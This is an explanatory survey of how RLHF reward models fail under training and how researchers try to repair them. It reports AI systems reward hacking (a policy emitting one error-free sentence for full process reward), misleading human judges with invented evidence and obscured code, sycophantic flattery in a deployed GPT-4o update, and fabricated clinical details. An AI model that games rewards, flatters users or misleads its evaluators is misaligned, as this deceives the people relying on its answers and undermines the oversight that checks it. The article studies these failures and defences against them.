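Most requests to a chatbot, such as for a summary or advice, have no answer key, so a reward model trained on people's preferences scores the answers. When reinforcement learning raises that score, the answers may have become more useful, because they are right more often or do more of what the prompt asked. They may have changed only in style, so that people like them more although they are no more correct. Or they may have become less correct even though people like them more. Approval rises in all three cases, so an experiment can tell them apart only if it measures correctness separately.

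### Approval without correctness

The best-known experiment of this kind dates from 2024 and used models that are now several generations old. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, chose two tasks with known right answers, but trained on rewards that imitated human judges. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

In the first task, a seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. One reward model was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, and another on people's judgements of similar arguments. In the second task, a programming model of the same size wrote Python programs. A pilot study had found that people checked such programs with two or three simple tests, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the benchmark's two easiest tests and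 0 otherwise.

After training, 35 freelancers judged answers about the stories. They had the story in front of them and three minutes for each answer. Ten students judged programs, which they could run, and had ten minutes for each. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
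|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. With the task-specific reward model, the judges were wrong 58.5% of the time, more often than if they had guessed at random.

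The judges had not become careless, since they used the full three minutes on the stories before and after training and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Wen and colleagues also calculated the last column only from questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the rise. When they trained the model on true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the wrong answers misled people far less often.

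The trained model's arguments were more consistent, and judges found its invented evidence more convincing. Its programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the students judging them relied on running tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program.

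### A reward model that had not seen the story

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later examined the code behind this experiment. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post on the ICLR conference's blog track, they report that the training software cut each story to about 480 tokens. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were given only the question, the two options and the argument, with none of the story.

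The policy therefore usually could not find the right answer, and the reward model could not identify it. In a re-run of the original set-up, the trained policy gave the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

Chandna and colleagues then gave the policy and the Chatbot Arena reward model the full stories. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore came from access to the full stories.

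Wen's team replied that the limits were deliberate, because people with little time can't check a long text either. But the paper did not mention the limits, and the people who judged the final answers had the story. Chandna and colleagues, however, did not repeat the human study or the other two settings. In the programming task, they found a milder version of the same fault, with about a third of the problem descriptions cut short.

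The human errors that Wen and colleagues measured are real, but they show what training can do when a reward model lacks the information to judge correctness, not that preference training misleads people in general. The DeepSeekMath conjecture concerns a similar situation but describes only half of this outcome. The policy did settle on a single letter as its answer, but its arguments also changed in a way that made people worse at spotting mistakes.

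The corrected run, by contrast, is evidence that training against a preference reward model can produce a real gain. It doesn't show that the policy acquired a new ability, though. With two options, 49% is about what guessing would give, and Llama 3.1 may already have been able to answer many of the questions.

### Exam scores and unfamiliar prompts

An older comparison found almost no effect on knowledge. For the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI gave the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams to GPT-4 before and after post-training with human feedback. The average score was 73.7% before and 74.0% after. Individual exams moved much more, in both directions:

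| Exam | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GRE Quantitative | 57.5% | 67.5% |
| US chemistry olympiad, local section | 51.7% | 63.3% |
| LSAT | 67.0% | 72.0% |
| SAT Math | 91.4% | 86.2% |
| SAT Writing | 90.9% | 84.1% |

Some of this movement is probably noise, because a single exam has few questions. Both GRE percentages are consistent with a 40-question test, on which ten percentage points is four questions. OpenAI concluded that post-training did not substantially alter the base model's capability. But a multiple-choice test could hardly have detected a gain in usefulness, because the model only chooses a letter and can't give a clearer explanation or a better-organised answer. OpenAI did not make the same comparison for written answers, because its sampling method probably favoured a model that follows instructions.

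*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024) examined written answers. It compared supervised tuning, in which a model imitates examples, with two ways of using a reward model afterwards, PPO and best-of-16. All the main models were based on the seven-billion-parameter version of the first LLaMA, and GPT-4 compared their answers with reference answers.

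In the summarisation task, the models were trained on Reddit posts and then tested on news articles. All three methods did worse on the news articles by similar amounts and ranked in the same order, with best-of-16 first, PPO second and supervised tuning last. The reward model's accuracy fell only slightly, from 75.8% on Reddit summaries to 71.6% on news summaries.

In the instruction-following task, PPO performed best on every test. On the most unfamiliar prompts, which asked for several steps that built on one another, its performance fell less than that of supervised tuning. On prompts that were less unfamiliar, the performance of both methods fell by about the same amount.

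The gain didn't shrink on the multi-step instructions, which is evidence that preference training teaches more than a manner suited to its training prompts. But a manner of writing can transfer to new prompts too, and PPO models tended to write longer answers, which a judge may reward. Kirk and colleagues checked that GPT-4's choices were a good stand-in for human preferences, so people would probably like the answers better on new kinds of prompt. They didn't measure whether the answers were also more correct.

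### More similar answers

In the same experiments, summaries were clearly less varied after PPO than after supervised tuning. Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts and measured how much the 16 differed. After PPO, summaries of the same post shared much more of their wording and were closer in meaning. A third measure, based on how often sentences contradicted or implied one another, showed no meaningful difference.

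They also compared summaries of different posts, taking one summary per post. These had become slightly more alike, as if the model had learned one style and used it for every subject. Best-of-16 used the reward model without this effect, so the reward model's scoring can't be the whole cause, and something about updating the policy must contribute.

Raising the KL penalty made the answers worse and less varied, even though a stronger penalty should keep the policy close to the supervised model, whose answers are more varied.

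Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful loss of variety in the instruction-following models, but they suspected their measures don't work well on long answers. The more recent *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* did find a large loss there.

A person who asks for one summary loses nothing if 15 more would have been similar. Similar outputs are a problem for someone who wants several story ideas. They also limit best-of-n sampling and further reinforcement learning, because both need varied samples to choose from.

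### Chat training that improves mathematics

If preference training changed only style, training on conversation should do little for mathematics. Yin, Fu and colleagues (*Where and What to Reward?*, 2026) tested this by varying the training prompts and the type of reward separately. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small 2025 model, on 5,000 prompts at a time, using PPO without a KL penalty. The reward was either a correctness check or a score from an eight-billion-parameter preference model that had no access to reference answers.

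The last two columns of the table show win rates on open-ended requests, with a larger language model as judge:

| Training prompts | Reward | MATH-500 | AIME 2024–2026 | HumanEval (programming) | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 71.6% | 7.7% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics | Check | 79.8% | 14.3% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics | Preference model | 78.8% | 12.5% | 81.1% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
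| Chat | Preference model | 79.2% | 11.7% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Training on chat with a preference model improved MATH-500 accuracy almost as much as training on mathematics with an answer key. Training with the answer key gave slightly better results on AIME, the hardest of these tests. Solutions with faulty reasoning fell from 26.6% of MATH-500 problems to 20.0%, and sound solutions with a misformatted answer were rare throughout, so better formatting doesn't explain the gain.

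Transfer in the other direction was weaker. Training with rewards for correct mathematics answers raised the AlpacaEval win rate to about 30%. A model trained elsewhere with a verifier, on 46 times as many questions from many subjects, did no better. Training with the preference model improved conversation only a little when the prompts were mathematics problems, presumably because correct solutions differ in few other ways that could be rewarded. Large gains in conversation required both a preference model and open-ended prompts.

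Some of the mathematics gain probably comes from eliciting skills the base model already had. One thousand chat prompts were enough to raise scores to 76.4% on MATH-500 and 83.5% on HumanEval, and further prompts added little. Programming scores rose by 24 points even when the training prompts contained almost no programming. Karan and Du's power sampling had produced gains of that size on HumanEval in older Qwen models without any training. Yin and colleagues found that pass@k on AIME rose at every k up to 32, but in earlier experiments base models often needed more than 32 samples to catch up. Their comparison also lacks a run with random rewards, which can improve some Qwen models.

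The gain in conversation is open to the opposite doubt, that the judge was simply responding to style. Yin and colleagues therefore used a version of the Arena-Hard score that discounts length and visual formatting. The chat-trained model still scored 77.0%, against 62.8% for the model trained with the mathematics checker. When they used a second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, the order stayed the same, but the lead on AlpacaEval fell from 31 points to 13. The direction of the result looks reliable, but its size depends heavily on the judge, and no people judged these answers.

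### How much of a gain is style?

Lambert argues in *How RLHF works, part 2*, a 2024 post on the Interconnects newsletter, that dismissing preference training as "just style transfer" undervalues style, because people benefit from a model that is easier and more enjoyable to use. He traces this reputation to the many public datasets in which GPT-4 picked the winning answers. The winners tended to resemble GPT-4's own answers in length and style, so training made that kind of text more likely.

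Developers reported conflicting results. Alibaba's Qwen team wrote that DPO made people prefer the model's answers but lowered its benchmark scores. Meta credited preference training with large improvements in Llama 3's reasoning and programming, and explained that the model could sometimes produce the right reasoning but failed to select it. By that explanation, even the gain in reasoning came largely from making the model more likely to give answers it could already produce.

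Some changes of style make an answer less trustworthy. *HARVE* (2026) is a benchmark that pairs good answers with versions altered to exploit reward models. Eight open reward models scored the good answer higher in 68% to 84% of pairs on average, depending on the model. But when the alteration removed hedges, one model did so in only 21% of pairs. A policy trained against that model would probably learn to sound more certain than it should.

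In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) measured how much of one reward gain depended on wording. They used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on AIME 2024 math problems, whose answers they could check. The only reward was the score from Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, which is a process reward model, not a preference model. The reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%.

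They then rephrased the trained model's solutions to AIME 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. The average reward was 0.246 for the original model's solutions, 0.641 for the trained model's and 0.472 for the rephrased ones. The share of the gain that disappeared was

(0.641 − 0.472) / (0.641 − 0.246) = 0.169 / 0.395 ≈ 43%

Tiwari and colleagues call the other 57% a content component because it survives rephrasing, but it shouldn't be taken for better reasoning. Almost none of the answers in training were correct, so most of that content was presumably wrong too. The researchers describe the result as elaborate but flawed reasoning.

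Rephrasing might also lower the score of any solution, and the experiment has no comparable figure for the original model's solutions. In a separate test on ordinary solutions, however, rephrasing lowered the scores that a larger reward model from the same family gave by only 0.02 on average. The dependence on wording may therefore have been almost undetectable until a policy learned to exploit it.

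When trained against a second process reward model, from the Qwen family, the policy stopped doing mathematics. That reward model detects the first wrong step, and the policy learned to write only one sentence, stating that it would solve the problem step by step. The sentence contained no error, so it earned the full reward, and accuracy fell to zero.

Both runs used a small policy on problems it could hardly ever solve. With so few correct answers to reinforce, exploiting the reward model was the easiest way to improve the score. The 43% describes only that one run, so it shouldn't serve as an estimate of how much of preference training in general is style.

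### Did training cause the failures?

A trained model's bad answers may be ones it would have given without the training. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these failures from ones that training introduced, using models that read images and text. The models had to answer harmless questions about a picture and refuse risky ones. The rewards came from automated rules, not human preferences, and a much larger model judged the results.

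Yao and colleagues measured the share of all answers that the judge classed as reward hacking. Their second measure, the Newly Rewarded Failure Rate, is the same share among only the questions where training had raised the reward. If the second is higher, the gains in reward are concentrated on bad answers. They found this in several settings and concluded that training was creating failures.

The measure doesn't quite establish that. If a model invented details of an image before training and invents the same details afterwards in a better-rewarded format, the measure counts this as a newly rewarded failure, although the failure is old. Counting the questions whose answers went from good to bad would be more direct.

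The study comes closer to such a count by comparing answers before and after training. When the reward checked structure and strongly favoured refusal, the judge rated 54.9% of the largest model's answers worse than before training, so the problem persisted even at 32 billion parameters. When the reward also compared answers with a reference, the share rated worse fell to 26.4%, and average quality rose slightly.

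In a separate test on reading charts, a reward for format alone grew to 4.7 times its starting value, while accuracy grew to only 1.1 times its starting value. The gain was almost entirely in style, whereas rewarding refusals raised the score and made the answers worse.

### When users' approval became a reward

The best-documented case in a deployed product is the sycophantic GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

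OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on several reward signals, such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers, and the weight given to each affects the result. The update included a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changes to memory, and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

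A hypothetical calculation shows how a modest change of weights can do this. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.5 higher than an agreeable one, while user ratings score the agreeable one 0.8 higher. If w is the weight on user ratings and 1 − w the weight on the primary signal, the candid answer's overall lead is

0.5(1 − w) − 0.8w = 0.5 − 1.3w

The candid answer's lead over the agreeable one disappears at a weight of about w = 0.38. With a KL coefficient of 0.04 and two answers that start out equally likely, the ideal policy at w = 0.35 gives the candid answer about three times as often as the agreeable one. At w = 0.42, with both signals unchanged, it gives the agreeable answer about three times as often as the candid one.

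OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good before the launch, but none of them tracked sycophancy. The company launched the update despite some expert testers' doubts because the users who tried it had liked it. The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. After seeing how the model behaved, OpenAI changed its system prompt by Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

The account is limited evidence. OpenAI called it an early assessment and published no experiment that removed only the ratings signal, so it is uncertain how much that signal contributed. The answers became worse by OpenAI's own standards for honest and responsible behaviour, but OpenAI gave no accuracy figures to show whether they also became less correct.

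In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records how someone feels when they read an answer, before they have acted on the advice. OpenAI said it would change how it collects feedback to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

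## What makes a reward model hold up under training?

After withdrawing the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would change how it collects feedback. This makes sense when the labels reward the wrong thing. When the labels are sound but the reward model misjudges new answers, developers can give it newer labels, train it differently, keep the policy away from answers it scores unreliably, or replace it with a direct check of the answers.

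Any of these remedies might delay the point at which true quality starts to fall. Few of the experiments attempt the harder test of whether the policy can solve problems it couldn't solve before. Most treat a large "gold" reward model as the true reward, so a better result could still come from sharpening or better presentation.

### Retraining on the policy's latest answers

A reward model usually learns from answers by an early version of the policy, so its training data become outdated as the policy changes. In an iterative version of DeepSeekMath's training, Shao and colleagues updated the reward model between rounds by training it further on new answers from the current policy. They mixed in 10% of the older data, presumably to keep the reward model accurate on earlier kinds of answer. New labels take little work when an answer key can supply them, but human judges have to make another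 batch of comparisons every round.

Gao and colleagues calculated how much such retraining should help if their law for reinforcement learning holds. A single run that moves the policy a distance d (the square root of the KL divergence) gains d(α − β log d) in gold score. Suppose developers split the same distance into k rounds, with a new reward model for each. One round covers d/k and gains

(d/k) × ( α − β log(d/k) )

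Adding up the k rounds gives

d( α − β log d + β log k )

The improvement over a single run is therefore β d log k. The α term is unchanged, so retraining doesn't help with the part of the problem that Gao and colleagues attribute to ordinary noise.

The derivation assumes that α and β are the same in every round and that the distances add up. The second assumption is plausible because, in their runs, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew steadily. They expect the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds, because the law breaks down at very short distances.

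With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gain from a single run peaks at 1.36, when d is 2.72. With four rounds, the formula predicts a peak gain of 5.44 at d = 10.9, both four times the single-run values. Each round in effect starts a new curve, so the formula predicts that the fourth round can add as much as the first.

Measured gains shrink sooner than that. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy, 70-million-parameter proxy reward models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Each round added comparisons of the latest policy's answers to 1,000 prompts. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth, policies that restarted from the initial model kept a positive score even at high KL. But most methods gained little after the third round,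 and all of them still showed some over-optimisation.

Training the reward model on the comparisons from every round worked best, partly because it had four times as much data by the end. However, a reward model trained only on the newest comparisons also did much better than the first reward model, with the same amount of data, so fresh data help even when the amount stays the same.

These results don't test Gao's formula cleanly. In the best-performing method, the policy was reset to the initial model at the start of every round, so its distance from that model didn't accumulate across rounds. Continuing from the previous round's policy is closer to the formula's assumption, but it performed worst. That policy over-optimised in the first two rounds, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. However, the predicted benefit depends on stopping each round before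 over-optimisation sets in, and every round lasted 6,000 steps, which was too long for that. Shorter rounds might have come closer to the prediction.

Restarting discards whatever the policy learned in each round, although the reward model keeps improving. It is therefore a good defence against over-optimisation but a poor way to build an ability that takes many successive updates. Wolf and colleagues also tried starting each round partway between the previous round's starting point and its final policy. Average scores rose steadily, but the runs that had over-optimised badly didn't recover.

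### Choosing which answers to label

New labels help only if they cover answers that the reward model overrates. If it overrates one answer in a thousand, 100 ordinary samples have a 90% chance of containing none of them.

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, propose a way to find such answers, called envelope sampling:

1. Train a policy against the current judge, despite its flaws.
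2. Sample answers from that policy and accept or reject each at random, with better odds for answers that the policy gives rarely.
3. Have experts label the accepted answers, and use the labels to correct the judge.
4. Go back to the original policy and train it against the corrected judge.

The reasoning rests on a bound. Call the policy's shortfall the amount by which its KL-penalised true reward falls below that of a policy trained on the true reward directly. With λ for the KL coefficient,

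shortfall ≤ C × V / (2λ)

V is the variance of the corrected judge's remaining error over the distribution that the labelled answers are drawn from. C measures how poorly that distribution covers the answers that matter. It is the largest ratio of an answer's probability under a policy to its probability of being sampled for labelling, across the trained policy, the ideal policy and every policy on a path between them. If one of these policies gives an answer with 50% probability, but the answer has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being sampled for labelling, C is at least 500.

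The envelope samples each answer in proportion to the highest probability any plausible policy would give it, where a plausible policy is one trained on a reward close to the current judge's scores. This makes the worst-case C as small as possible. The true reward must also be close to those scores, and Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that developers usually can't verify this.

They tested the method on 58 trivia questions, each with one right answer and one wrong answer that the user claims to believe. The language model chose the wrong answer 3.1% of the time. Optimising it against a judge that favours agreement raised this to 37.7%. With 256 labels on samples from the original model, the figure was still 33.5%, because nearly all those samples were correct answers. With 256 labels on envelope samples instead, it was 2.1%. They calculated these figures for a choice between two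 answers, without training the network.

A second test used real training. A small Qwen model wrote clinical notes from transcripts of medical visits, and a judge scored the notes for completeness. The judge gave credit for vital signs such as pulse and blood pressure even if the note had invented them. In each run, GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the judge's scoring criteria on the basis of eight labelled notes, and the small model then trained with DPO. Another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, stood in for physicians and rated quality from 0 to 1. The untrained model scored 0.651, and these are the results after 64 updates:

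| Source of the labelled notes | Quality | Severe fabrications, out of 192 notes |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.589 | 29 |
| Model trained against the flawed judge | 0.680 | 1 |
| Envelope | 0.666 | 4 |

Most of the benefit came from labelling notes written by a model that had already learned to exploit the judge. The extra preference for rare answers added no measurable benefit here, but it matters more when the judge overrates several kinds of bad answer by different amounts. In a simulation of that case, the trained policy concentrated on the most overrated kind, so labelling its answers corrected only that error. Envelope samples exposed the other errors too.

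After 128 updates, quality was 0.658 with envelope samples and 0.563 with samples from the original model, compared with 0.651 for the untrained model. The method clearly prevented the drop in quality, but there is little sign that training against the corrected judge made the model better at writing notes.

### Preserving what the base model knows

New labels are expensive, so other researchers try to make better use of existing ones. Developers usually build a reward model by replacing the part of a language model that predicts the next token with a score head that has random initial weights. To judge unfamiliar answers, the reward model needs the hidden representations that the language model learned from a vast range of text, but training through the new head can distort them.

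Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, keep the original head alongside the new one. Both use the same hidden representations, and training minimises

(1 − a) × preference loss + a × text loss

where a sets the balance. In the version that worked most reliably, the text loss is lower when the original head gives the preferred answers a higher probability. The network therefore has to remain a competent writer while it learns to score.

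These are the accuracies for reward models built on Gemma-2B with 40,000 training pairs. The last two columns are unfamiliar datasets:

| Reward model | Familiar data | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden representations frozen | 63.9% | 68.6% | 68.2% |
| Standard | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| Three standard models combined | 69.9% | 72.2% | 71.1% |
| With text loss | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |

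Freezing the representations gave the worst results, so the network needs to adapt to its new task. The text loss improved accuracy by 8.4 points on HHH-Alignment, a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, but by only 2.7 points on familiar data. With 40,000 training pairs, its effect on RewardBench's reasoning pairs ranged from a loss of 3.3 points for one Gemma-2B model to gains of more than 20 points for Mistral 7B models.

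The gains carried over to optimisation. When a 7B reward model chose among up to 405 answers, the gold score rose by about 1.5 with the text loss and about 0.5 without it. Under PPO, the gold score fell early with standard reward models but kept rising with the regularised ones. That run made only one pass through 20,000 prompts, so the score might still have peaked in a longer run. The gold model and the 7B reward models also came from Mistral 7B, so the gold score wouldn't reveal any flaw they share.

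Another method that needs no new labels addresses a different symptom. Dou, Liu and colleagues, in *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning*, found that as PPO changed the policy, their reward model gave increasingly similar scores to different answers. They measure how well it separates k new answers to a prompt with

J = (2/k²) × Σ σ( |rᵢ − rⱼ| )

where the sum runs over all pairs of answers. For each update, they temporarily shift the reward model's weights in the direction that increases J. With the shifted weights, they calculate the usual preference-loss gradient on the old labelled pairs, and then apply that gradient to the unshifted weights. The effect is to learn more from old comparisons that also help to separate the new answers.

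With Llama 2 7B as the policy, performance improved for several rounds and then fell. On summaries, GPT-4 preferred the trained policy to the starting model in 51% of comparisons after the first round, 78% after the fourth and 72% after the fifth. In two dialogue tasks, performance peaked in the third round. Each comparison used only 100 prompts, so any single drop could be due to chance, but performance fell in all three tasks, with both GPT-4 and human judges. The method also beat ordinary PPO, though Dou and colleagues used their best round for that comparison, which biases it in the method's favor.

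A larger J means only that the scores are further apart. J rises just as much when a wrong answer's score moves further above a right one's, and only the old comparisons indicate which answer should score higher. Accuracy on the original kind of comparison stayed about the same. The gaps between new answers widened, but that doesn't necessarily mean the reward model ranks them more accurately.

### Ensembles and their shared errors

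Developers often don't know in advance where a reward model will fail. One warning sign is disagreement within an ensemble, a group of reward models trained on the same data from different random starting points. Developers can average the members' scores, use the lowest score, or subtract a penalty for disagreement:

reward = average score − c × variance of the scores

where c sets the size of the penalty.

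*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested these rules on reward models with 44 million parameters and up to 12,500 answers per prompt. Best-of-n didn't over-optimise with the lowest score or the disagreement penalty. Averaging alone didn't prevent it when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. Under PPO, the lowest score and the disagreement penalty reduced over-optimisation, but eliminating it also required a small KL penalty.

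An ensemble's protection depends on its members making different mistakes. Suppose each of four reward models overrates 1% of answers, and the ensemble uses the lowest of their four scores. If their errors are independent, the lowest score is too high for only one answer in 100 million. If they all overrate the same answers, it is too high for 1% of answers, and the ensemble is no better than one model.

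Real ensembles fall between these extremes. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles generalised better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Both kinds beat a single reward model, but some forms of reward hacking persisted because every member made the same kind of error. A theorem by Monteiro Paes and colleagues explains why adding members doesn't solve this. As an ensemble grows, the policy trained on its average score approaches the policy for the members' shared mean reward, so independent errors cancel out but any bias in that mean remains.

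Large ensembles also take a lot of compute to run. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) replaces three separate networks with one network that has three score heads, and reports similar gold scores under PPO. Since the heads share almost all their weights, they would probably make more of the same errors than separate networks would on answers very unlike the training data.

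### Keeping the policy within the reward model's data

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, directly estimate whether an answer resembles the reward model's training data, rather than inferring unreliability from disagreement. Their reward model also has a head that predicts the next token, trained on the answers in that data. If this head gives a token essentially no chance of following the text so far, they call the token unsupported. An answer is unsupported if it contains any unsupported token.

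The reward model was much less reliable on unsupported answers. It agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons with supported answers, about as often as on its test set, but on only 58.1% of those with unsupported answers, not far above chance. The share of unsupported answers also grew during training. These results are some of the most direct evidence that unfamiliar answers are a cause of over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues had suspected this but not tested it.

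Dai and colleagues' training method, Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization, changes the value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from each token. The method assigns the lowest possible value to unsupported tokens and leaves the values of supported ones unchanged. A KL penalty, by contrast, discourages any departure from the reference model, even towards answers that the reward model can score accurately.

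Dai and colleagues trained a 7B policy against reward models of three sizes and scored it with an 8B gold model. With their method, the gold score kept rising at all three sizes, while most alternatives over-optimised, including two ensembles of four reward models. Their method also stayed stable at larger KL divergences than PPO with a KL penalty did.

This approach makes a flawed reward model safer by discouraging answers outside its data. Dai and colleagues prove that their idealised method reaches the best policy among those the data supports, but a better answer may well be unsupported. For example, the penalty discourages a correct new kind of proof if it needs a step unlike anything in the data. The policy can still find some new solutions by combining familiar steps in new ways. Unfamiliar questions are a bigger difficulty because they may have no supported answer at all, a problem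 Dai and colleagues leave to future work. The DeepSeekMath conjecture requires a reward model that can judge unfamiliar answers, whereas this method avoids them.

### Reward models that check the work

Judging an unfamiliar solution correctly may require working through it. In *AgentV-RL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) built a mathematics verifier that reasons over several turns and can run Python code. It checks each solution in two passes. The forward pass tests whether each step follows from the one before. The backward pass starts from the final answer and tests whether it satisfies the problem's conditions, which can expose a solution that reads smoothly but leaves one out. The solution's score is the probability the verifier assigns to the verdict "True".

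To train their verifier, a 4B Qwen model, the researchers had a language model write example checks of right and wrong solutions, and kept the checks that reached the correct verdict. The verifier first imitated 15,000 of these examples, then trained with GRPO on 50,000 more samples, with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one.

The table shows accuracy when different scorers choose the best of 128 solutions. Gaokao 2023 consists of problems from China's university entrance exam:

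| Scorer | MATH-500 | GSM8K | Gaokao 2023 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B outcome reward model | 55.4% | 91.5% | 44.4% | 40.0% |
| 7B process reward model (Qwen2.5-Math) | 70.2% | 95.4% | 54.3% | 46.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning in text only | 72.4% | 92.2% | 51.9% | 36.7% |
| AgentV-RL, 4B | 79.0% | 93.3% | 57.4% | 53.3% |

On every benchmark, the small verifier beat an outcome reward model more than ten times its size, with a lead of 23.6 points on MATH-500. The abstract's figure of 25.2 matches the lead over a weaker 8B model. The process reward model was still better on the easy problems of GSM8K, and the 6.6-point difference between it and the verifier on AIME amounts to two problems.

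The change in accuracy as candidates are added matters more for training. When the number of candidate solutions increased from 32 to 128, the verifier's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 73.8% to 79.0%, the 70B reward model's stayed near 55%, and that of one of the weaker process reward models fell from 38.8% to 33.8%. The verifier showed no sign of the best-of-n trap on MATH-500 in this range. The comparison with plain Qwen3-4B can't isolate the benefit of tools, because AgentV-RL also had extra training and the two-way check.

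Choosing among finished solutions makes the selected answer more accurate without changing the policy, so these results can't show whether training against the verifier would add ability. A policy under training would also have many more chances to find the verifier's mistakes. Reasoning doesn't always make a judge a better training reward. In Raychev and colleagues' story-writing experiment, the best policy was trained against a large judge that gave its verdict without reasoning first. A verifier that runs code over several turns is also slow, and it would have to check every answer produced in training. DeepSeekMath's reinforcement learning produced about 9 million answers in one pass through its questions.

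### Replacing the reward model with a check

Rules such as those DeepSeek used for R1's reasoning problems aren't learned from training data, so they apply equally well to new and old competition problems. They also make mistakes, but a policy has much less to exploit in a comparison with an answer key than in a neural reward model.

The main drawback of rule-based rewards is that most requests to a chatbot have no answer key. Training on problems that do have one only partly makes up for this. In Yin and colleagues' comparison, training on mathematics with a checker improved chat answers much less than training on chat with a preference model did. DeepSeek still used learned reward models for general requests when training R1, so that part of the training was open to the faults that the rules avoided in mathematics and programming.

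A pass-or-fail check can also leave a policy with nothing to learn from on the hardest problems, where every answer fails. Sun and colleagues avoided this on their programming puzzles by giving partial credit, and their result is stronger evidence of new ability than any result from the experiments with repaired reward models. But the tests for those puzzles could measure partial success, which a comparison of final answers can't do.

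Checking answers exactly does not guarantee new ability either. Yue and colleagues trained models using answer keys, and those models still solved no more problems than their base models when both had many attempts. Removing the reward model's errors prevents the policy from learning to exploit them, but training can reinforce better solutions only after the policy finds them.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* combined two of the other remedies to train a model to write proofs, which answer keys can't check. It used a verifier that reasoned before scoring, and retrained that verifier repeatedly as the policy improved. Its result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad shows that training with a learned scorer can work well even without an answer key. The result doesn't show how much the verifier contributed, because the base model and the amount of computation also changed from the original DeepSeekMath.
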